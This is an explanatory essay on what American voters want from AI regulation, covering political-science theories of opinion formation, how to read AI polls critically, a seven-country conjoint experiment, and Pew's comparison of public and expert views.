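# What voters want from AI regulation, and why they may differ from experts

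## How voters form opinions on policy: the background

Public opinion on AI regulation is a new subject, but political scientists have studied how citizens form views on policy since the 1950s. They have worked mostly in the United States and mostly on issues such as taxes, welfare and health insurance. Their findings give reasons to expect some patterns in opinion about AI and to doubt others.

In a survey from the autumn of 2026, 76% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026). Yet few voters named AI as the reason for their vote in that November's midterm elections. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026), which reported on another survey from that autumn, found growing support for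 the president and Congress making AI a priority, though AI still ranked behind inflation and the economy.

"More regulation" can also mean several different things. Pollsters ask about at least five policies:

- Safety testing rules would oblige developers to check powerful AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before release.
- Limits on development would slow, cap or pause the building of more capable systems.
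- Worker protection covers measures such as retraining, severance pay and restrictions on replacing staff with software.
- Data centre limits would restrict where companies may put the large computing sites that train and run AI, or make them pay more for the power and water they use.
- Federal preemption is a national rule that overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter.

US senators have had to take a public position on only one of the five policies, preemption. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's spending and tax bill, as Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues recount in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The five policies burden different people, so someone who favours one may well oppose another.

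### Why voters know little, and what they use instead

The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard account of voters' ignorance in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Suppose a voter could work out which of two candidates would serve them better by studying an issue. The expected benefit of studying is the gain from having the better candidate win, multiplied by the probability that this one vote decides the election. Studying is worthwhile only if that benefit exceeds the value of the time and effort it takes. If the better candidate is worth $10,000 to the voter and the chance of casting the deciding vote is one in ten million, the expected benefit is a tenth of a cent, which is less than the value of the time it takes to read the first page of a bill. Political scientists call the result rational ignorance.

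On this account, an intelligent voter can care a great deal about whether AI stays under human control and still have no good reason to learn what a pre-release safety test involves. People tend to know what they pick up without effort, through their work, the local news or their electricity bill.

The small chance that one ballot will change a policy also casts doubt on another of Downs's assumptions, that voters pursue their own interests. People who vote against their financial interests will almost never lose money because of their own vote, so they can follow conscience or loyalty instead. Survey respondents risk even less by doing the same.

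Voters who do not study an issue can still form an opinion on it by using party cues, which are information about where a party or its leaders stand. Friesen and Hibbing (2016) describe research in which citizens look to the elites of their own party for help in judging current political topics. Scholars disagree about how well this works. Some argue that even citizens who pay little attention usually make reasonable choices when the political environment supplies reliable cues. Kuklinski and colleagues (2001) note in *The Political Environment and Citizen Competence* that, according to critics, American politics gives voters considerably less help than this argument assumes.

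The critics have a good case on AI, at least for 2025, because Republican voters looking for their party's position would have found two conflicting ones. A Republican president's bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, but 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium, and nearly every Republican senator then voted to remove it.

Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects weigh more in people's judgment. For example, one leaflet might describe a planned data centre as a source of construction jobs and another might describe it as a drain on the water supply, and both may be accurate. A frame need not mention any party, but parties are among the main sources of frames. Friesen and Hibbing cite work by Jacoby from 2000 in which the two major parties frame government spending differently and citizens respond accordingly.

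Salience is how much an issue weighs in a voter's choice, as distinct from what the voter thinks about it. A choice between two candidates can be pictured as a sum over issues, in which each issue contributes how much closer one candidate stands to the voter than the other does, multiplied by the weight the voter gives that issue. AI has almost no effect on the sum if its weight is close to zero. It has no effect, whatever its weight, if the candidates hold the same position or the voter cannot tell them apart. That may well have happened in 2026. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 39% of American adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. A very large majority for regulation can therefore have a very small effect on votes, even if people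 answered the survey sincerely.

### One's own interest and the country's

By self-interest, survey researchers usually mean a policy's expected effect on a person's own income, job, bills or property, as distinct from that person's values or concern for others. Sociotropic concern is concern for how a policy affects the country or other people, regardless of how it affects oneself.

The political scientists Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet made the contrast between personal and national concerns famous by studying why governing parties lose votes when the economy does badly. *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior* (1979) tested the obvious explanation, that people who had lost money punished the party in power, against data on individual voters in the congressional elections of 1956 to 1976. It found that personal economic grievances had hardly any influence, and that voters' judgments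 of the national economy mattered more. *Sociotropic Politics* (1981) named this pattern "sociotropic" voting.

Before scholars made much use of surveys, most observers argued that voters acted on their own financial concerns (Lockerbie, *Economics and Politics*, 2006). Survey findings upset that view, and some scholars took them as proof that voters are generous. *No Man is an Island* (2011) cautions against this conclusion, because voters may support whichever party seems best for the country in the expectation that they will benefit too. Much of what changes a household's finances in a given year, such as a promotion or a divorce, also has nothing to do with the government. Personal finances and votes would therefore be only weakly correlated even if voters were selfish, as long as they blamed the government only for what it had caused.

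About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that the government should make protecting US workers a priority in its approach to AI. People afraid of losing their own jobs would give that answer, but so would retired people worried about a grandchild and anyone who thinks mass unemployment would be bad for the country. We can't separate these motives by looking at overall support, but we can partly separate them by comparing people whose jobs are at risk with people whose jobs are not.

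### When self-interest predicts opinion

Researchers have made such comparisons for many issues. David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed the American research in the early 1990s and concluded that self-interest generally has only a weak effect on what people think about policy.

In a much-cited study, *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980) found that having a personal stake in an issue made very little difference to people's policy preferences or votes. Longstanding "symbolic" attitudes, such as ideology and party identification, had major effects. The study covered four disputed issues of the time: unemployment, national health insurance, law and order, and busing (sending children to schools outside their neighbourhood to end racial segregation). Lau and Heldman (2009), in *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and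 Support for Public Policy*, used national election surveys from 1972 to 2004 and again found that symbolic attitudes mattered more than self-interest, both for health insurance and for guaranteed jobs and incomes. The result on guaranteed jobs is probably the most relevant of the classic results for AI, because a guaranteed job is about as close as the older surveys come to a policy on automation.

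*Open versus Closed*, a book on the psychology of economic opinion, draws on twenty years of surveys and experiments. It concludes that politically active Americans' attitudes to government's role in the economy do not come from self-interest, even though people who follow politics closely might be expected to be better at spotting what they stand to gain. Their attitudes have more to do with the personality traits that also underlie the culture wars.

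Self-interest can have a weak effect on opinion on average and still have a strong effect in particular cases. Jack Citrin and Donald Green, in *The Self-Interest Motive in American Public Opinion* (1990), argued that self-interest shapes opinion when the stakes are large, certain and visible, and when people can see a clear link between the policy and their own situation. Cigarette taxes meet all these conditions, because smokers know that they will pay the tax, roughly how much it will cost them each week, and when it starts. Smokers oppose such taxes far more than non-smokers do.

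Chong, Citrin and Conley (2001), in *When Self-Interest Matters*, tested when self-interest shapes opinions on policy. They ran a national survey experiment on Social Security reform, the tax deduction for mortgage interest, and health benefits for domestic partners. For each issue, they randomly assigned people to one of three versions that raised different considerations before asking for an opinion, so that differences in the answers would show the effect of those considerations. People were more likely to recognise their own interest and act on it when their stake was clear or when the survey had prompted them to think about personal costs and benefits. Prompting them to think about the country weakened the influence of self-interest but did not remove it. People with little at stake relied more on their values. This implies that a campaign message telling people what a policy will cost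 them can bring out self-interest they had not been acting on.

Timing matters too. In the experiment reported in *Revisiting the self interest versus values debate* (2010), participants judged a made-up proposal to increase tuition. Their financial interest predicted their attitudes more strongly when the increase was near, while their views about equality did so when it was in the distant future. This is one experiment on one invented policy, but the result fits Citrin and Green's emphasis on certainty.

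### The objection that the definition is too narrow

In *Self-Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes* (2017), Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban argue that this literature understates the influence of self-interest. *The American Voter*, the founding study of opinion in the 1950s, gave self-interest a key role in views on social welfare, and Weeden and Kurzban think that original conclusion was closer to the truth.

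In ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest*, Weeden and Kurzban object partly to how researchers define self-interest. Researchers commonly call it self-interest when an unemployed person favours unemployment benefits, but "group interest" when a member of a minority favours equal treatment for that minority. Weeden and Kurzban argue that both policies help the person concerned as well as strangers in the same position, so it makes no sense to call support for only one of them self-interested. Most people also benefit when their friends and allies do, which further complicates the distinction. Under the wider definition, characteristics such as education, religiosity and sexual orientation become signs of what a person stands to gain or lose.

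Critics think the wider definition counts too much as self-interest. A review on Econlib (2015) objects that education might change opinions by giving people more accurate beliefs about what policies do, without changing their interests. It also argues that the size of a benefit matters. For example, one free hamburger lunch a year doesn't explain why volunteers spend a day every week in a soup kitchen.

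In *Rejoinder to Weeden*, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that he would change his mind if Weeden and Kurzban added standard control variables such as ideology to their analysis, those variables had small effects, and the estimated effects of self-interest shrank by less than a quarter. Whether this test is fair depends on where ideology comes from. If people become liberals partly because liberal policies benefit them, controlling for ideology removes some of the effect the study is trying to measure. But if ideology comes from upbringing or temperament, leaving it out attributes some of its effect to self-interest. Survey data from a single moment cannot show which explanation is right.

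The effect of self-interest is somewhat easier to study in opinions on AI than in opinions on welfare. Most Americans acquired their ideology and party long before anyone offered them a policy on AI, so controlling for ideology and party should hide less of that effect. Education is a less reliable guide to self-interest, because well-educated office workers are among those whose tasks AI can do and are also more likely to have read about it. A direct measure of the threat to a person's job, home or bills is safer than a demographic stand-in.

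### What to expect for AI

Put together, the conditions predict that self-interest will matter a good deal for some AI policies and hardly at all for others.

Losing a job to AI would matter a lot to a worker, but the loss is uncertain and would come later. An accountant who reads that AI may replace accountants does not know whether or when it will, or whether it will instead make an hour of an accountant's time more valuable. It is also unclear which laws would help, since a safety test for new models would not protect the accountant's job. People in threatened occupations therefore probably hold much the same views on general AI regulation as everyone else. Their views will probably differ more on a rule that names their occupation, and the difference will probably grow as layoffs get closer.

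A nearby data centre, by contrast, is visible, and its neighbours can tell when the planning hearing is and which decision would stop it. The gap in opinion between neighbours and people who live far away should therefore be larger than the gap between workers whose jobs are threatened and those whose jobs are secure. Neighbours may not all lean the same way, since a new site can bring tax revenue and construction work as well as noise and pressure on the water supply. Distance is also an imperfect measure of how much people have at stake if the cost of new power lines is added to bills across a whole region.

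The worst outcomes people fear from AI would affect everyone, so self-interest gives them little reason to differ over safety testing and limits on development. Values, trust and party cues should explain most of the differences in opinion. Even Kurzban accepts, in Penn Arts & Sciences Magazine's *Democracy May Be Less Deliberative Than You Think*, that self-interest may not matter on issues far from everyday concerns. The survey by Agsten and Bruine de Bruin offers early support, identifying distrust of large technology companies as a key predictor of wanting regulation. Among daily users of AI, 73% wanted the government to do more, compared with 76% of people who never use it, even though daily users might seem to have the most to lose from restrictions. This small gap is weaker evidence that self-interest matters little than it looks, because many users may expect regulation to make the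 products better.

Voters' opinions are likely to be least firm on preemption. Hardly anyone could say what they personally gain from a state law rather than a federal one, so question wording and cues should easily change people's answers. Some of those answers will be non-attitudes, made up on the spot by people who had no opinion before the interviewer asked.

These predictions would be wrong if surveys showed that accountants support general AI regulation much more than plumbers of the same age and party do. That would mean either that the threat to jobs has become clear sooner than the argument above assumes, or that Weeden and Kurzban are right about how much self-interest shapes policy views.

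An analyst assessing a claim about what voters want from AI policy should first check which policy the survey question described and whether specialists would answer the same question differently. The analyst should then compare people who have a personal stake in the policy with people who don't. If their opinions differ little, the next step is to check whether party loyalty or the messages people have heard explain those opinions. After that, the analyst should ask whether the opinions are stable, and then whether they changed anyone's vote.

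## How to find out what voters want from AI regulation

Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) found that 57% of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI "significantly". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Opinion may have moved between April and September, when the two polls came out, but most of the gap is probably due to the questions, since someone can support safety standards without wanting the government to regulate AI "significantly".

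### Who answered

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania publishes enough detail about its surveys to show how to check one. For the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, the research company SSRS surveyed 1,330 adult US citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. When asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 65% said too little, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Those who said too little included 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans.

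The margin of error for the whole sample is plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. It reflects chance in who gets sampled. If SSRS repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 3.5 points of the true figure. For 1,330 people picked purely at random, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,330), or 2.7 points. But the answers also need weighting so that the sample matches the population in age, sex, race, education and region, and this makes the results less precise. The spring edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a "design effect" of 1.68 from weighting, which raises the margin to 2.7 × √1.68, or 3.5 points.

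Estimates for subgroups are much less certain. The same calculation for the 519 Republicans gives a margin of between 5 and 6 points around their 53%, so the spring survey cannot really show that a majority of Republicans held this view, despite the claim in the press release. The sample had only 115 independents, with a margin of about 11 points. The summer edition of Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted spring respondents who gave no party as independents, which lowered the spring figure for independents from 72% to 61%. The respondents' answers had not changed, but independents no longer appeared nearly as keen on regulation as Democrats.

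In June and July, 68% of all respondents and 58% of Republicans said "too little". The overall rise is too small to distinguish from chance, but the Republican majority looks a little more secure.

Results also depend on whether a poll covers all adults, registered voters or likely voters. Verasight, a survey company, matched its respondents to voter files and found that 59% of those who had voted in the 2024 general election wanted significant regulation, compared with 50% of those who hadn't. Among people who had voted in a primary, 71% wanted it. If that pattern holds elsewhere, polls of all adults slightly understate voters' support for regulation.

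It is harder to tell from a headline how a poll recruited its respondents. Annenberg uses a probability-based panel, which means the company running the panel picks people at random and invites them. Many cheaper polls use web panels of volunteers. Weighting can correct for too many graduates among the volunteers, but it can't correct for people who enjoy online surveys liking technology more than others do.

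### What the question said

Two 2026 poll questions about who should look after AI safety show how much wording can change a result. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, found that voters preferred government-led standards to company-led standards by 62% to 24%. But when Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI, 43% chose companies, 28% the government and 26% an independent third party. Campaigners and lobbyists could use these results to make opposite claims about whether voters want companies to regulate themselves.

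The third option explains part of the difference, since its supporters would have had to choose another answer without it. But even if all of them had chosen the government, the companies' share would still have been 43%. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 14% chose neither side, and adding all of them to the companies' 24% gives only 38%. So the word "responsible" probably matters too. A carmaker is responsible for making its brakes work, but few people would conclude that carmakers should write the brake standards. The polls' different samples may also account for some of the gap. A clean test would give each wording to a random half of the same sample.

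Polls disagree even more on whether Washington or the states should regulate AI. When Annenberg asked in the spring which should take the lead, 52% said the federal government and 15% the states. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a compilation by an advocacy group that opposes federal preemption, reports that voters trust the states over the federal government by more than three to one. Both results could be right, because a voter may think AI needs national rules but distrust the people who would write them now. We can't infer much from either result about how that voter would judge an actual preemption bill.

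Poll results depend as much on the alternative offered as on the proposal. In one AI Policy Institute question, respondents preferred mandatory standards for the most advanced models to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the no-regulation option put all responsibility on users. Few opponents of new AI laws would describe their position that way, since they usually argue that existing laws on fraud or product liability are enough. Respondents also preferred the same standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66% to 21%. This comparison is more informative because some people do want such a ban.

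Support also changes with the purpose a question gives for regulation. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that 68% favoured regulation to ensure public safety, while 61% favoured it to ensure economic stability. Other questions combine two proposals. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters think it is essential or important for presidential candidates to have a clear plan for "AI regulation and job protection". A voter who cares only about jobs or only about safety would say yes.

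### Agreeing, and not knowing

Some respondents agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads to them. They may be polite or in a hurry, or they may assume that a statement in a survey is probably sensible. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. It is most likely among people who have no opinion on the subject, and many people have none on AI policy.

Suppose that 10% of respondents agree with any statement and the rest split 60 to 40 in favour of stricter AI rules. If a poll asks whether people agree that "AI needs stricter rules", 64% will say yes (10 + 0.9 × 60). If it uses the opposite statement, 46% will say yes (10 + 0.9 × 40). The two figures add up to 110% because 10% of respondents would agree with both statements. A pollster can detect this overlap by giving each statement to a random half of the sample, but not by using only one statement.

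Public Citizen's memo reports that 81% of likely voters agree that Congress should not ban states from enforcing their own laws to protect children's safety and privacy online. Some of that agreement comes from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a poll presents, and some from the mention of children. The finding is still some evidence that voters dislike preemption, but weaker evidence than the 81% suggests. Verasight also used agree-or-disagree items, and 78% agreed that AI will increase unemployment. Only a very large bias could have produced that result if most people did not hold this view. But 51% also agreed that AI will improve their daily life, and even a small bias could have determined whether more people agreed or disagreed with that statement.

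Leaving out a "don't know" option pushes people without opinions into choosing one of the answers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans in the October AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, which leaves almost nobody undecided. When Blue Rose Research (2026) asked a similar question in March, 57% said too fast, 26% said the right pace, 2% said too slow and 15% were not sure. Excluding the undecided raises Blue Rose's "too fast" figure to 57/85, or 67%, which eliminates the apparent seven-point rise in concern between the two polls.

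In Annenberg's spring survey, 1% of respondents were not sure whether the government had done too little, and 33% were not sure whether the federal government or the states should lead. Annenberg seems to have offered "not sure" only on the second question, so the gap exaggerates the difference in knowledge. Still, a third of respondents chose that option, and they might well have given an opinion without it.

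### Whether the question named a cost

About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately and could call all of them high priorities, so the ratings show what people value but not what they would give up for it.

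A question that makes people choose is better, but it can still leave out what they would have to give up. *Trump and AI*, a September 2026 survey of likely voters, found that 76% said they prioritised safety, while 12% said innovation. That may partly reflect the wording, since most people would pick "safety" over almost any abstract noun.

Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey by the polling company Change Research, which told 2,702 registered voters that stricter rules might cause the United States to lose its lead over China in AI. A majority still preferred the stricter rules. This is some of the better evidence that support for regulation is more than a reflex, because respondents had heard the opponents' main argument. However, losing that lead is a remote harm, and it falls on the country rather than on respondents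 personally. Research on self-interest suggests that a cost with a date and a dollar figure would reduce support more, for instance a higher price for the AI tools a respondent uses at work.

### Who paid

Organisations that campaign on AI can usually get favourable poll results without inventing numbers, by choosing which questions to ask, how to describe the other side and which results to publish. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reported on a web-panel survey of 2,830 likely voters in January 2026 and quoted an ally calling for AI legislation "now". News organisations and universities also have an interest in frightening results, which get more attention, but they don't usually need the answer to favour one side.

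The best check is to see whether independent polls get a similar answer. In October 2026 Reuters and Ipsos surveyed registered voters, and 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). In the same poll, 57% said the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said so of Congress. The party gap is 19 points, against 24 in Annenberg's spring survey. (Annenberg's question invites people to grade the government, and Republicans may be reluctant to give a Republican administration a bad mark.)

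Sponsorship hardly affects how much outright opposition to regulation a poll finds. The AI Policy Institute found that 8% wanted no regulation, Annenberg found that 8% thought the government had done too much, and Verasight found that 9% wanted only minimal regulation. The questions and sponsors differ, yet all three polls put committed opponents at less than a tenth of the public. But a sponsor's choice of answer options can influence how enthusiastic everyone else appears. Verasight found that 57% wanted significant regulation and 34% wanted some, whereas a two-way choice groups people who want modest rules with people who want a licensing regime.

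Sponsors also don't always get the results they might like. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a poll for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whose congressional campaign the AI industry had opposed. Half of the 1,502 registered voters polled said AI was moving too fast, well below AP-NORC's 64%, and the full sample ranked AI last among 13 issues.

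The Reuters/Ipsos poll also suggests that voters fear more than job losses. In it, 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers, more than said so of competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). As with AP-NORC's list of goals, respondents could say yes to every item, so AI's ten-point lead over the next threat is more informative than the 84% itself. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same poll, adds that 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future.

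Polls find that most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but only about a fifth chose a ban on more powerful systems when the alternative was mandatory standards. Some of those who didn't choose the ban might still favour a temporary pause or a cap on computing power, which neither question offered.

### Choosing between whole proposals

A conjoint experiment deals with several of these problems. Researchers show people two proposals side by side and ask which they prefer, so respondents can't agree with both. A computer picks the features of each proposal at random, so researchers can use thousands of these choices to estimate how much each feature helped a proposal win.

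Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and set either national or international rules. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare, after reading a short text on the benefits and risks in each domain.

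People chose proposals with the safety purpose about 56% of the time and proposals with the innovation purpose about 44% of the time, a gap of just over 12 points. The purpose was assigned at random, so the proposals' other features were the same on average and cannot explain the gap. People preferred government over firms by only 2.9 points, and international over national rules by the same amount. The safety gap was similar for the workplace (12.1 points), policing (11.8) and warfare (13.7). In the workplace, people had no clear preference between government and firms.

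The 56% understates how often safety won against a different purpose, because it includes pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose. In those pairs one proposal always wins and the other loses, so the purpose scores exactly 50% whatever people think of it. If the computer had drawn every feature independently, half the pairs would have been like this, and safety's success rate in the other half, x, would follow from 0.56 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × x, which gives 62%.

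Lundgren and Tallberg's survey software did not allow two identical proposals in a pair, which slightly changes the calculation. Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals. After the software draws the first, seven remain for the second, and three of those have the same purpose as the first. So the purpose matches in 3/7 of pairs, or 43%, and differs in 57%. With the unrounded rate of 56.3%, the equation becomes 0.563 = 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × x, which gives x = 61%. This means that when one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation, respondents chose safety about 61% of the time. For each of the other two features, they chose the more popular version in between 52% and 53% of the pairs that differed on it.

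The 61% is a share of choices, not of people. We would see it if 61% of people always chose safety and 39% always chose innovation. We would also see it if 22% always chose safety and the other 78% ignored the purpose and in effect chose at random, since 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.61. In the first case the public is divided, and in the second it is mostly indifferent, with a committed minority. A politician would want to know which is true, but the two cases have the same average.

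There are some signs that respondents were indifferent, or at least rushed. The proposal on the left won 55.8% of the time, so being on the left raised a proposal's chance of winning about half as much as being the safety proposal did. Placement was random, so this doesn't bias the results. About 39% of respondents also failed a demanding attention check, which told them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Careless answers pull every result towards 50%, but the preferences were only slightly stronger among people who passed.

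### Differences between countries

The table gives the gaps from Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment in percentage points. The second column converts the safety gap into how often people chose the safety option when the two purposes in a pair differed. A minus sign means people tended to prefer the opposite, and † marks gaps that are not statistically significant.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Pairs won by safety | Government over firms | International over national |
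|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 69% | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 65% | 2.8 | 0.4† |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 62% | −3.0† | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 58% | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0† | 53% | 1.6† | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3† | 51% | 10.5 | −4.0 |

The results from China show why question format matters. Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. Chinese respondents agreed most, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale. They also rated every proposal in the experiment higher than people elsewhere, which Lundgren and Tallberg attributed to a different way of using rating scales. But when Chinese respondents had to choose between proposals, they showed almost no preference for safety over innovation. An analyst who had only the agreement question would have concluded that the Chinese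 public was the most cautious of the seven.

In the *Trump and AI* poll, 86% of the people who picked a side picked safety. In the experiment, where safety was one part of a package, it won 65% of the American pairs that differed on it. The preference is still clear, but safety matters less to people when they have other things to consider. The American result on government against firms was close to a tie, which suggests that many Americans have no strong view on that question. That may be why the AI Policy Institute and Verasight got opposite answers.

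### Who wants what

Occupation made no significant difference to whether people agreed that AI requires regulation. On the seven-point scale, professionals and managers, other skilled non-manual workers and manual workers were all within a tenth of a point of people outside the labour force. This fits the expectation that self-interest has little effect on views about AI regulation in general. But the test is weak, because the analysis was exploratory and its broad categories group translators, whose work AI can already do, with surgeons.

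In the experiment, people who expected AI to affect them badly favoured safety more strongly. This was true even for policing and warfare, where most people's personal stake is hard to identify, so self-interest may not explain the pattern. A general dislike of AI could lead people both to expect bad effects and to favour safety.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology had no significant effect on agreement that AI requires regulation, and that it did not shape choices between proposals. This may be compatible with the party gaps in American polls, because the study pooled seven countries and measured ideology by views on income equality, public ownership and government provision. An American can hold conservative views on all three and still differ from other conservatives on AI because of what a president has said about it.

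Lundgren and Tallberg did find differences by social position when they compared people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. Among those with all three, the safety gap was 8.5 points smaller and the preference for government over firms was 8.6 points larger. These well-off professionals are not AI experts, but most people who write and lobby on AI policy come from this group, and they may underestimate how much safety matters to everyone else.

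### What the experiment leaves out

Every proposal in the experiment was for regulation. Respondents could rate both proposals low, but could not choose to have no new rules. They also didn't see anything as specific as a safety test or a limit on data centres. A law aimed at "strengthening people's safety" could be strict or require almost nothing.

The proposals also didn't describe any specific downsides. Respondents who chose safety gave up a proposal to strengthen innovation, but they weren't told that, for example, a medical tool would arrive two years later or an employer would move abroad. Change Research's question about China is better in this respect, although the conjoint is the better experiment. Researchers could combine the two by adding a cost to the conjoint as a fourth feature, such as a rise of $5, $20 or $50 in a household's monthly bills. The results would then show how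 much people would pay for the safety purpose.

The other large omission is party labels. Voters usually hear who is for and against a bill before they hear what is in it. A Republican who chose the safety proposal in most of the nine pairs might still oppose a safety law from a Democratic Congress, and the experiment could not have predicted that.

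## How to compare voters with experts

Comparing voters with experts on AI regulation requires deciding which experts to ask. AI researchers know how the systems work and where they fail. Economists know how earlier technologies affected workers, and policy specialists know what a regulator can check and enforce. Elected officials may know little about any of this, but they make the decisions. These groups disagree with one another about AI, and people within each group often disagree even more.

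### Who counts as an expert

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so every survey team has to build its own list. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) used people with papers in a large online archive. They emailed 99,516 of them in mid-2024 and received 4,260 usable responses, a rate of about 4%. Respondents worked in 92 countries, and 77% had jobs at universities or other research organisations. Academics also dominate the sample of 272 AI risk specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only about 4% of those who gave an employer worked for a company building the most advanced models. Surveys of "AI experts" therefore reflect the views of people who study AI more than those of people who build the leading systems.

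Experts also disagree about what will happen. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts about AI from computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company staff. About half of the variation in those forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

Experts also disagree about policy. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of expert views on European AI policy, found that ratings of a proposed scientific body for AI varied much more than ratings of the EU's reliance on industry self-regulation. When the Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, asked its European panel about slowing the use of AI, many answered "uncertain". One of them, Olivier Blanchard, was not sure what slowing down would mean in practice or how anyone could enforce it. In July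 2026, hundreds of prominent economists signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". Axios reported that everyone could agree AI was a huge question for the economy, but they agreed less on what society should do about it.

### The Pew surveys

The best-known comparison of voters and experts comes from Pew, an American research centre that put many of the same questions to both. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. The adults, who answered in August 2024, belonged to a panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random. To find experts, Pew listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as engineering. It then emailed those who lived in the United States and asked them to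 confirm that their work or research related to AI. The experts answered between August and October 2024.

Pew weighted the public's answers to match the population, but it could not do the same for the experts because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession. Strictly speaking, the expert figures describe only the 1,013 experts who replied.

| Share who... | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
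| expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| think AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| expect AI to improve how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| expect AI to lead to fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% |
| expect AI to lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| are highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
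| are highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| are highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |

A small part of the gap in optimism arises because most of the experts were men. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Overall, 56% did, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, reducing the 39-point gap by six or seven points.

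The experts were more hopeful than the public, but they were just as worried about bias and inaccurate information. O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their researchers' answers with existing surveys of the UK public. Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. But both groups picked the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from all over the world and the public surveys were from 2023.

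O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. About 11% named malicious use and 7% jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival, and another 4% named keeping AI aligned with human values and under control. These figures can't be compared with the 62% of US voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who worried about losing control of AI, because the researchers had to choose a single worry.

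The public and experts gave Pew almost the same answer on AI regulation. According to *What Do You Think About AI?* in Communications of the ACM, 58% of the public and 56% of experts worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. Another 16% of the public and 21% of experts were unsure (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*), so at most about a quarter of either group worried more about excessive regulation.

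This is good evidence against the claim that people who understand AI don't want it regulated, but weaker evidence that experts and voters want the same rules, since people with very different policies in mind could give the same answer.

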